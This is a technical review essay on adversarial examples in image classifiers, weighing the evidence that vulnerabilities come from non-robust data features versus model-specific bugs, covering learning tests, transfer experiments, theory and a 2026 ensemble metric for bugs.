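Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of a useful, non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on the data and differs only on other inputs. Gabriel Goh, another commenter, built a similar case by adding a useless, fragile term to a robust feature. The sum is still useful because of the robust feature, but the added term makes it non-robust. Evidence that datasets contain fragile patterns that are predictive in themselves therefore has to come from the experiment, not the definition.

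### The learning test

The test on CIFAR-10 has four steps:

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) on the ordinary training images.
2. Perturb every training image towards another class $t$, using targeted PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5.
3. Label the perturbed image $t$.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only, then measure its accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

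Spreading this budget evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels, so to a person the new training set looks simply mislabelled. The researchers chose $t$ either at random or by a fixed rule that gives each class the label of the next, so every cat is labelled "deer". They repeated the test on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

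| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Training with random labels gives higher accuracy, but the result is harder to interpret because of what Goh calls robust feature leakage. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by up to 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each assigned label. This creates a weak correlation of the right sign, from which a network could learn a visible feature.

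Labelling each image with the next class rules this out. In the two-class case, every cat is labelled "dog", and the attack lowers its visible feature only from +1 to +0.9. That feature is still strongly associated with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would get almost every ordinary test image wrong. Goh's artificial feature also fails here, because the attack would change its useless term and leave its predictive term attached to the wrong label. The 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, is therefore good evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class on unaltered images.

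A control experiment supports this. Ilyas and colleagues built the same next-class training set using an adversarially trained network, which resists small perturbations because it was trained on perturbed images with correct labels. A new network trained on this set assigned the next class to 65.5% of test images and the correct class to 5.8%. When the perturbations came from the standard network, the new network assigned the next class to only 16.2%. Relabelling alone therefore teaches a network the wrong labels, and only perturbations from a vulnerable network override the visible content. With random labels, the robust network's perturbations still gave 25.2% accuracy, which could well be leakage.

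Results vary with the dataset and the type of perturbation. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) repeated the test with a different network and reported 42.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with next-class labels and L2 perturbations, close to the original figure. With L-infinity perturbations, accuracy was 51.5%. On handwritten digits, the L2 version gave 38.4%, but the L-infinity version gave only 10.3%, no better than guessing. Perturbations confined to a few pixels gave 16.8% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on both digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Strokes and outlines are hard to override with a few pixels, so a perturbation may fail this test even if it contains features, because the network learned the visible ones instead.

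The test also can't measure how much of a perturbation consists of features. Even if most of a perturbation's length is specific to the attacked network, that part still correlates with the target label throughout the new training set, and the new network may well learn it. That part is useless on ordinary images, but it does no harm as long as the network has also learned the shared patterns. An accuracy of 43.7% is therefore compatible with the previous section's estimate that training noise accounts for most of a perturbation's squared length.

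Eric Wallace raised a different concern, suggesting that the learning test is a form of distillation, in which one network copies another. He showed that networks can learn to classify from images that a model has mislabelled, without any adversarial perturbation. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the new network can have a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights, and that copying the features the first network uses is what they hypothesised. This seems right, because copying features that only worked for the first network would not help with new images.

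### Learning and transfer across architectures

If networks learn similar non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses one network's features should also affect the others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer with five architectures. They trained each one on the next-class set made with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the next-class set were fooled more often when trained normally. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting a transfer only if the second network chose the target class, and found the same relationship.

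The comparison covers only five architectures, and similarity to the source could produce the same relationship. An architecture that processes images much as a ResNet-50 does would learn the ResNet-50's patterns easily and would also tend to use them after normal training. The relationship could therefore come from the architecture-dependent component as well as the data-dependent one. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this, noting that only certain architectures may be able to learn the features that cause adversarial examples.

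Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, removing non-robust features from the data. They adjusted a random training image until it produced the same activations in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer as a chosen target image, then gave it the target's label. Features that this network ignores should then have no systematic relation to the label. A network trained in the standard way on such images reached 85.4% accuracy on ordinary test images and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. Standard training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Because the training method was the same, the difference in robustness must come from the data. But at a budget of 0.5, the network trained on the modified images reached only 21.9%, against 70.9% for the adversarially trained network, so the modified images preserved only part of that network's robustness.

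### Nakkiran's perturbations without features

Nakkiran asked whether a perturbation can fool a network without containing such features. A standard attack follows the gradient towards the target class, so it tends to add whatever the network associates with that class. An attack that changes the network's label from dog to plane might make the picture bluer, for instance, because planes usually appear against the sky. He aimed to make perturbations that avoid this kind of change.

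He trained one ResNet18 as the target of the attack and ten more from fresh random initialisations as an ensemble. Let $f$ be the attacked network, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ the ensemble, $y$ the true class and $c$ the target class. His attack minimises

$$L_f(x,c) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L_{f_i}(x,y).$$

The first term falls as $f$ moves towards the wrong class, and the second falls as the ensemble becomes more confident in the right one. The attack proceeds like PGD, with both gradients in each step:

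$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t - \alpha\Big[\nabla_x L_f(x_t,c) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L_{f_i}(x_t,y)\Big]\Big).$$

The usual PGD sign step or rescaling applies to the whole bracketed expression. This method counteracts the shared component at every step of the attack, whereas He et al. remove it after the attack has finished.

Nakkiran used ten steps, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 2.5. He counted a perturbation as transferring if a newly trained ResNet18 outside the ensemble chose the target class. He then repeated the learning test with next-class labels.

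| Perturbation | Fools attacked network | Transfers to new network | Learning test: correct class | Learning test: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A transfer rate of 0.8% is practically none, since a network with 95% accuracy gives any particular wrong label to about 0.6% of unaltered images on average. The attack fools its target on 98.6% of images, so nearly every image has an adversarial perturbation of this kind within an ordinary budget. Nakkiran calls such perturbations bugs, meaning aberrations of one classifier that are not intrinsic to the data distribution.

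The ensemble term removes the target class's features from the perturbation, but it also rewards adding features of the true class. The method of He and colleagues has a similar problem when it subtracts more than the full projection. The extra support for the true class probably lowers transfer, and in the learning test it ties that class's features even more closely to the next-class label. The figure of 2.5% therefore does not show what would happen with a perturbation that was neutral for all other networks. Nakkiran also tried subtracting the ensemble's gradient towards the target class, which is closer to a neutral version. This worked well for small budgets, but he preferred the published loss because it was easier to optimise at larger ones. The existence claim still holds, because the perturbation fools $f$ and cannot do so through a pattern that the other ten networks associate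 with the target class.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's second argument uses a dataset in which small perturbations should be harmless. Every image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all white (every pixel at +1) or all black (every pixel at −1), with random noise between −0.1 and +0.1 added to each pixel. 10% of the images carry the wrong label. No small step in any direction turns one kind of image into the other. A classifier that takes the average brightness tells the colours apart perfectly, and an L-infinity perturbation below 0.9 cannot change its output.

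He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed the predicted class of almost every test image. The same network had been robust after its first pass through the data.

Wrong labels and pixel noise are both necessary. If every label were correct, the network could fit the training set by brightness alone. Without pixel noise, a mislabelled white image would be identical to the correctly labelled ones, and no network could fit them all. When the data has both kinds of noise, the network can memorise the mislabelled images by their pixel noise, which requires its output to change sharply over short distances.

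Fitting the label noise is enough to make a classifier vulnerable at a budget of 0.2, although the data would permit robustness up to 0.9. Nakkiran doesn't give this calculation, but it is short. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 at every pixel, so if a classifier has fitted even one white image labelled "black", every white image lies within 0.2 of a point that it classifies as black. The remaining factor of 20, from 0.2 to 0.01, must come from how this network classifies the points between training images.

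*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports the same mechanism more generally. When a classifier fits its training set perfectly, its error under attack rises with the proportion of wrong labels in that set, though its accuracy on ordinary test data can remain good. The paper suggests that mislabelled or atypical examples partly explain why classifiers trained on real data are vulnerable.

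The squares also make it harder to separate the effects of noise, architecture and data. Two networks trained on the same 10,000 squares would have to memorise the same mislabelled images, so perturbations might transfer between them even though the underlying distribution has no fragile pattern. In a transfer test, the vulnerability would then appear data-dependent, although it came from the labelling errors in one training sample. Nakkiran does not report such a test. Training the second network on a fresh sample of squares would show whether the transfer depends on shared labelling errors.

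### The reply, and what each side established

Engstrom and colleagues replied that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs in models won't remove it. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, and that they did not think adversarial examples come purely from the dataset.

That is a fair account of what their experiments support, but the original abstract invited the stronger reading. It says adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of *non-robust features*", and the introduction calls vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well. The paper does acknowledge Nakkiran's counterexamples in a footnote.

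They then used Nakkiran's result as support. His perturbations don't transfer, and a new network can't learn the target classes from them. They fall on the same line when added to the plot of the five architectures. This is better evidence than the original five points, because Nakkiran kept the architecture the same and changed only the perturbation, so similarity between architectures can't explain the relationship. However, his loss suppresses both transfer and learnability by design, since a perturbation that makes ten networks more confident in the true class could hardly contain much for an eleventh to learn about another class.

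One part of the reply is weaker. Nakkiran had suggested that features merely leak into standard perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues answered that if the leak were small, a network trained on next-class labels would learn mostly from the visible content, whereas theirs chose the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for 16.2%. But Nakkiran's own L-infinity run with ordinary PGD gave the reverse order, with 23.7% for the correct class and 40.4% for the next. His L2 run gave 33.2% and 27.3%, with a perturbation budget five times theirs. Whether a network learns more from the perturbation or the visible image evidently depends on the attack and the training set-up, so neither outcome is a general fact about non-robust features.

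The two sides disagree less on the main question than the titles of their papers suggest. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary attacks produce perturbations containing patterns that generalise to new images. Nakkiran showed that the same images also have adversarial perturbations without those patterns, and that overfitting can make a model vulnerable even when the data do not. Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant. Neither side measured how much of an ordinary perturbation belongs to each kind.

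### Why a perturbation can contain the training data

In 2019 nobody had a mathematical account of why the learning test works. Kumano and colleagues gave the first one, for networks with a single hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the training images are nearly orthogonal to one another, in which case an earlier theorem shows that long training produces a linear decision boundary:

$$F(z) = \sum_{n} \lambda_n y_n\,(x_n\cdot z) = w\cdot z, \qquad w = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n,$$

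where the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive. The gradient of $F$ is $w$, so the perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ towards a label $t$ is $\varepsilon\, t\, w/\lVert w\rVert$. It looks like noise, but it is a weighted sum of all the training images, with their correct labels as signs.

Now train a second network on the perturbed images $x_n + \varepsilon\, t_n w/\lVert w\rVert$ with random labels $t_n$. The same theorem applies, with new positive weights $\lambda'_n$. Each image enters the sum multiplied by its label, so its perturbation is multiplied by $t_n$ twice, and $t_n^2 = 1$. Dividing by $\sum_n\lambda'_n$ gives

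$$F'(z) = \frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\,(x_n\cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The first term comes from the visible images with their random labels, and its contributions largely cancel. The second term comes from the perturbations, which all contribute in the same direction and reproduce the first network's boundary. With enough images, the second term dominates for most inputs, except those that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

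The proof needs perturbations that shrink as the training set grows, which is unrealistic. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, later removed both this restriction and the orthogonality assumption, but required a very wide hidden layer. The perturbation of an image $x_n$ then points along

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k} y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n$$

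for the simplest loss they consider, where $T$ is the training time, $N$ the number of training images and $\Phi$ a positive weight that is larger for training images similar to $x_n$. The remainder $\xi_n$ includes a contribution from the random initial weights. Its size stays bounded up to logarithmic factors, while the sum can grow with training time and with the number of pixels. So in this setting most of a long-trained network's perturbation can come from the data.

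This result is hard to reconcile with the estimate that training noise makes up most of a ResNet18 perturbation, probably because the theory assumes a very wide network. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the required width grows with the square of the number of input values per image, so CIFAR-10 would need over nine million units. Networks this wide barely change their hidden weights during training, unlike practical ones. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since 100 units were enough in an experiment with 100-dimensional artificial data. But the theory covers only two-layer networks, so its "features" are sums of raw images rather than the patterns that a deep network detects.

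Neither paper proves that the features are non-robust, and the first explicitly leaves the question open. The vector $w$ could be the difference between the average images of two classes, which could be as visible as black and white squares. With random labels, the theory therefore applies equally to robust feature leakage and to the mechanism Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

The first paper also tested the theory on images of pure random noise, to which the researchers added perturbations from a network trained on real data. They then trained a new network only on these images, with the target classes as labels. Although the images had no visible content to help or mislead it, the new network correctly classified 28% to 33% of real handwritten digits and 26% to 30% of clothing images. For CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that noise differs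 too much from natural photographs for the network to learn features that work on them.

### Shared features and different mistakes

Two networks fooled by the same perturbed image often choose different wrong classes, although they should make the same mistake if transfer comes from shared features. Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that the same mistake is more common but that different mistakes occur even between similar networks. They argue that networks can detect the same non-robust features and use them differently. This is plausible, but it makes the feature hypothesis harder to refute, since the hypothesis now fits both the same and different mistakes. Training on perturbed images remains the stronger evidence because that test could have failed.

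Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They tested these features in three kinds of training that don't use class labels: contrastive learning, where a network learns to recognise two altered versions of one image as the same; masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Non-robust features were of little use in these kinds of training, while robust features and ordinary images worked well in all three. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

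This doesn't contradict the learning test, since Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with a label. A faint pattern can predict the class without helping to fill in a missing part of the picture. But the result does limit what "features of the data" can mean here. The patterns are in the images, but a network comes to depend on them only through training on labels.

Li and colleagues also found, more damagingly for the original paper, that networks trained normally on images that supposedly contain only robust features were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Ilyas and colleagues had checked their 48% figure with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second type of attack. If much of that robustness disappears under better attacks, filtering the dataset removes less of the vulnerability than they reported, and more of it must come from the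 model or its training.

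## Measuring how much of an ordinary attack is specific to one trained model

The exchange between Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran left open how many ordinary adversarial examples rely on features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tries to answer this. It defines an *adversarial bug* as an adversarial example that works without adding or removing predictive features of the data, and it treats bugs as blind spots of one particular set of trained weights.

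They use a perturbation's effect on retrained copies as a proxy for the features it contains, because those features aren't labelled. They reason that copies trained with different seeds reach similar decision boundaries and therefore rely on the same features. A perturbation that alters those features should change the copies' outputs too, whereas a bug should barely affect them.

### The ensemble metric

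Let $\tilde f(x)$ be the average output of an ensemble of four further copies of the attacked network, each trained with its own seed. Write $P$ for the ensemble's class probabilities on the original image, $Q$ for those on the perturbed image, and $M$ for the average of $P$ and $Q$. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two outputs is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}.$$

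It is 0 when the outputs are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. The metric divides this distance by a typical one:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho_{y,c}}.$$

Here $y$ is the class of the original image and $c$ the class of the adversarial example. The denominator $\rho_{y,c}$ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs on a clean image of class $y$ and a clean image of class $c$. A confident ensemble gives larger distances than a less confident one, and dividing by $\rho_{y,c}$ corrects for this.

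Suppose there are only two classes, and the ensemble gives every clean cat image a 0.95 probability of being a cat and every clean dog image a 0.95 probability of being a dog. The denominator is then 0.845. If a perturbation fools the attacked network but lowers the ensemble's cat probability only from 0.95 to 0.94, the distance is 0.019 and the metric is 0.02. If it instead lowers that probability to 0.10, the distance is 0.788 and the metric is 0.93, so the perturbation changes the ensemble's output almost as much as replacing the cat with a dog would.

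Crawford and colleagues report the share of adversarial examples below cutoffs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Even 0.10 is strict. In the two-class example, lowering the cat probability from 0.95 to 0.90 gives 0.096, and a perturbation that completely fools one of the four copies but has no effect on the other three gives 0.32. An example can therefore exceed 0.10 just by having some visible effect on the ensemble, even if it doesn't transfer well.

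### Checks on the metric

Crawford and colleagues tested whether the metric tracks features by repeating the learning test with ordinary perturbations and with perturbations from Nakkiran's attack, which are designed to have little effect on retrained copies. With random target labels, networks trained on ordinary perturbations reached 62.0% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, while those trained on Nakkiran's perturbations reached 11.3%. With next-class labels, the accuracies were 33.4% and 7.8%.

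The 11.3% result complements Nakkiran's own because it used random labels, which largely avoid the bias that pushes his next-class results below chance. It is close to the 10% expected from guessing, so these perturbations seem to contain almost nothing a new network can use.

The second check used data augmentation. The networks had trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, which should encourage them to rely on features that survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples with 100 PGD steps and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, applied the same augmentations to them, and ran the attacked network on them again. The network still gave ordinary examples their target label 95.1% of the time. For examples from Nakkiran's attack, it did so only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% reverted to the label of the source image.

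Some of this striking difference may have little to do with features. Nakkiran's loss also rewards evidence for the true class, and the attacked network is probably as sensitive to that evidence as the ensemble is. Once augmentation disrupts the network-specific part of the perturbation, this extra evidence favours the source label. An ordinary attack with such a large budget may also push an image deep into the target class, while Nakkiran's two competing loss terms may leave it just across the boundary, where a small change could send it back. A fairer control would stop the ordinary attack as soon as the network was as confident in its examples as in Nakkiran's.

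The two sets are also extremes. On CIFAR-10, almost no ordinary examples counted as bugs even at half this budget, so the test doesn't show that the low-scoring examples ordinary attacks produce at small budgets are equally fragile. Crawford and colleagues suggest that stability under augmentation could be used to measure bugs, though this would work only for networks trained with augmentation and would depend on how strong the augmentation was.

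### How the share of bugs changes with the budget

The main experiments used ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The attack was targeted PGD with 100 steps and an L-infinity budget. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples whose metric was below 0.10, followed by the network's accuracy under attack in parentheses.

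| Budget | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | SVHN, standard | SVHN, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | – | 34.7% (47.7%) | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 42.8% (78.8%) | 21.5% (17.5%) | 14.2% (82.1%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 36.6% (61.6%) | 10.3% (4.0%) | 9.4% (63.2%) |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% (14.2%) | 1.2% (0.7%) | 7.0% (15.9%) |
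| 32/255 | – | 3.5% (1.4%) | – | 1.3% (1.3%) |

On a standard CIFAR-10 network, most successful attacks at 1/255 are bugs by this measure, and almost none are at 8/255. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. At 1/255, it falls from 64.3% to 51.4% when the cutoff is lowered to 0.05, and to 23.1% at 0.01. On SVHN at 3/255, 34.7% of examples are below 0.10, but only 0.4% are below 0.01.

These are shares of successful attacks, and few attacks succeed at the smallest budget. The standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.1% of unaltered images correctly, and the attack at 1/255 lowers that by 27.6 points. Multiplying the loss of accuracy by the share of bugs gives a rough estimate of the percentage of all test images that bugs account for, which rises from 18% at 1/255 to 36% at 3/255, then falls to 14% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

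Bugs still exist at 8/255, since Nakkiran found a non-transferring perturbation for nearly every image at that budget. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs usually need a smaller perturbation than features do, and that gradient attacks switch to non-robust features once the budget passes a certain threshold.

However, the same pattern could appear without any switch. PGD tends to use the whole budget even when a smaller step would be enough, and a longer step in the same direction moves the ensemble further. In the two-class example, each 1/255 of budget might lower the ensemble's log-odds for "cat", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.5. At 1/255, the cat probability would fall from 0.95 to 0.92 and the metric would be 0.06, so the example would count as a bug. At 8/255, the probability would fall to 0.26 and the metric would be 0.76, so it would count as a use of features. The direction is the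 same in both cases, so the proportion of it that retrained copies share is also the same.

The metric can also count a perturbation as a bug just because the image is closer to the attacked network's boundary than to the copies' boundaries. Suppose the attacked network is barely confident that an image shows a cat, while its four copies are very confident. A tiny step along a direction that all five networks respond to could fool the attacked network and barely change the copies' outputs. This example would count as a bug, although the only thing specific to the attacked network was its low confidence in that image. Such cases should be most common at 1/255, because so small a step succeeds mainly on images already near the boundary.

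Measuring each perturbation just after it crosses the attacked network's decision boundary would remove the effect of unused budget. Comparing only images on which the attacked network and its copies are equally confident would deal with the second problem.

The results fit those of He and colleagues, who found that ordinary perturbations transferred to retrained copies much better as the budget grew. Nakkiran's figures show that a high metric may be a poor guide to transfer. With ordinary PGD at 8/255, a new network chose the target class on only 52.1% of images, yet at the same budget Crawford and colleagues classed 99.8% of examples as something other than bugs. The networks and the number of attack steps differed, but much of the gap is probably due to the strict cutoff and to copies whose output changes a great deal without reaching the target class.

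### Adversarially trained networks

Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as encouraging networks to learn more robust features. Whether the table supports this depends on which figures are compared. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, bugs make up 36.6% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network and 0.2% of those on the standard one, which appears to contradict the claim that adversarial training protects against bugs.

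It's fairer to compare the networks at budgets where they are about equally accurate. The standard CIFAR-10 network has 66.5% accuracy at 1/255, and 64.3% of successful attacks on it are bugs. The adversarially trained network has 61.6% accuracy at 8/255, and its share of bugs is 36.6%. By this comparison, adversarial training reduces the share, though more than a third of successful attacks still leave the ensemble's output nearly unchanged. On SVHN, the adversarially trained network has a lower share than the standard one at 5/255 and a slightly lower share at 8/255, but a higher share at 16/255, where the standard network has almost no bugs left.

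### Sharpness and bugs

Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images, moving each image in two random directions. Around examples with a high metric, the loss for the target class was about as flat as the loss for the correct class around ordinary test images. Around bugs, the loss for the target class had a narrow minimum, so small random changes to the image quickly made that class less likely. These plots are illustrative and show only single images, but they are consistent with the fragility of Nakkiran's examples under augmentation.

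This led them to sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. Instead of lowering the loss at the current weights $w$ alone, SAM lowers the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon;\,x,y)\Big].$$

Here the flatness is with respect to the weights, while the plots show flatness with respect to the image, but the two are related. If a layer computes $Wx$, changing its weights by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W\,x$ to the output, and changing its input by $\delta$ adds $W\delta$. Later layers that are robust to one of these changes may therefore be robust to the other.

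*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to explain why SAM makes networks somewhat harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.125), accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.7% after standard training and 51.8% after SAM with $\rho=0.4$. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same, at 94.5% and 94.7%. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget gave 79.5% under attack but only 84.5% on unaltered images.

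They attribute the improvement to robust features. Their mathematical model has one robust feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and $n$ weak features, each with a mean of only $\eta$ in the direction of the label. Let $W_R$ be the weight that a linear classifier gives the robust feature, divided by the total weight it gives the weak ones. Then

$$W_R^{\text{standard}}=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta},\qquad W_R^{\text{adv}}=\frac{\eta}{\eta-\varepsilon}\,W_R^{\text{standard}},\qquad W_R^{\text{SAM}}\approx\Big(1+\tfrac23\epsilon^2\Big)W_R^{\text{standard}}.$$

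In the last formula, $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to the weights. Adversarial training with a budget of $\eta/2$ doubles the relative weight of the robust feature, whereas SAM with $\epsilon=0.1$ raises it by less than 1%. SAM's effect is in the right direction, but the model gives little reason to expect a large improvement from it. Zhang and colleagues caution that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to networks with many layers.

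Crawford and colleagues instead propose that SAM removes bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. The table again shows the share of bugs, with accuracy under attack in parentheses.

| Budget | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, SAM | SVHN, standard | SVHN, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | 27.8% (79.1%) | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | 34.7% (47.7%) | 0.2% (64.0%) |
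| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 21.5% (17.5%) | 0.1% (29.4%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | 10.3% (4.0%) | 0.0% (8.3%) |

The CIFAR-10 figures for 1/255 fit this explanation well. Assuming SAM leaves accuracy on unaltered images at about 94%, bugs account for roughly 18% of test images after standard training and 4% after SAM. Other successful attacks account for about 10% and 11%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the drop in bugs. At 3/255 the protection is mostly gone. Bugs fall from about 36% of images to 14%, but other successful attacks rise from 55% to 73%. Most of the images on which bugs no longer succeed are still vulnerable to perturbations that also affect the ensemble.

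As a more direct test, Crawford and colleagues estimated how large a perturbation has to be to manipulate features. Their attack looked for the smallest successful perturbation, using gradients from the ensemble alone and stopping when it fooled the network of interest. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size was 0.38 after standard training, 0.38 after SAM and 1.61 after adversarial training. On SVHN, the sizes were 0.65, 0.59 and 1.03. The results therefore show no sign that SAM makes the shared features more robust.

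The 0.38 also helps to explain Zhang and colleagues' results. Their L2 budget was about a third as large, so many of their successful attacks were probably too small to change features. Removing bugs should make the most difference to attacks of that size. The networks differed, though, and the sizes varied widely between images.

It's less certain that sharpness causes bugs. Crawford and colleagues trained the ensemble in the same way as the attacked network, so SAM changed all five networks. If SAM makes retrained copies more alike, perturbations will transfer better and fewer of them will count as bugs, regardless of the sharpness around each image. Testing examples from SAM networks on a standard ensemble, and examples from standard networks on a SAM ensemble, would help separate these explanations.

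### Why robust datasets give little robustness

The metric is also relevant to the "robust datasets" of Ilyas and colleagues, which were meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from CIFAR-10 and trained a network on it in the standard way. The network's accuracy was 84.5% on unaltered images, 42.2% under attacks with a budget of 3/255, and 2.0% at 8/255. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 83.2% and 61.6% at those two budgets.

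Li and colleagues took this kind of gap as evidence that some vulnerability comes from the model rather than the data. If so, attacks on the new network should mostly be bugs. At 8/255 only 9.6% were bugs, and on SVHN 14.0% were. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to have none. They then used the network's internal activations to build another "robust" dataset. Its images looked like the starting images rather than the targets, as also happens when the activations come from a standard network. When they come from an adversarially trained network, the target class is visible.

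They explain this by citing evidence that robust features can be combinations of many useful non-robust ones. A dataset can preserve the combination, but a new network may still learn the fragile parts separately. On this view, the features a network uses depend on both the dataset and how the network processes its input. This makes "data feature" a less clear-cut category than the metric suggests.

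The 9.6% is incomplete evidence for this. At 5/255, bugs made up 30.9% of successful attacks on this network, twice the share for a standard one, so the two networks still differ. The four copies probably also trained on the altered images, in which case any pattern they share could come from how the researchers made those images rather than from CIFAR-10.

Alternatively, the apparent robustness may partly reflect a failure of the attack. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained a small convolutional network on a robust dataset and measured 52.9% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but 0.0% under AutoAttack. The network had become so confident near correctly classified images that its gradients almost vanished, leaving PGD with no useful direction to follow. Crawford and colleagues used only PGD, so their counts could leave out images on which it failed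 for this reason. The problem may be smaller in their case because they trained with data augmentation, which Tsilivis and colleagues did not use. Li and colleagues, who investigated the role of augmentation, found a much smaller difference on a robust dataset at 4/255, with 14.35% accuracy under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack.

### What a same-architecture ensemble can't separate

All four copies in each ensemble have the same architecture as the attacked network. A perturbation that exploits a bias of ResNet50 would therefore also affect a ResNet50 ensemble, and Crawford and colleagues would count it as using data features. The metric separates out the noise-dependent component but does not distinguish the architecture-dependent component from the data-dependent one. This matters because He and colleagues found a sizeable architecture-dependent component for two of their four architectures.

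The metric also assumes that different seeds lead to similar decision boundaries. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence for this in convolutional networks, but acknowledge that it may fail when performance varies a lot between training runs. Jordan's retrained networks, however, differed a great deal on individual images, and the effect of a small perturbation depends on the boundary near each image. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label. For MNIST networks, the seeds that did best on one test set also did best on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%, so the differences between seeds were stable properties of the trained networks. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

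If seeds also differ in which non-robust features they learn, a pattern that predicts the label could look like a bug because only the attacked network relies on it. The learning test could detect this, but Crawford and colleagues ran it on Nakkiran's specially constructed perturbations. Running it on the low-scoring examples that ordinary PGD produces at 1/255 or 3/255 would show whether a new network can learn anything from them. Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and uses of features probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that some features may leak even into perturbations designed to avoid them. The shares in the tables would therefore change with where the cutoff is placed on that spectrum.

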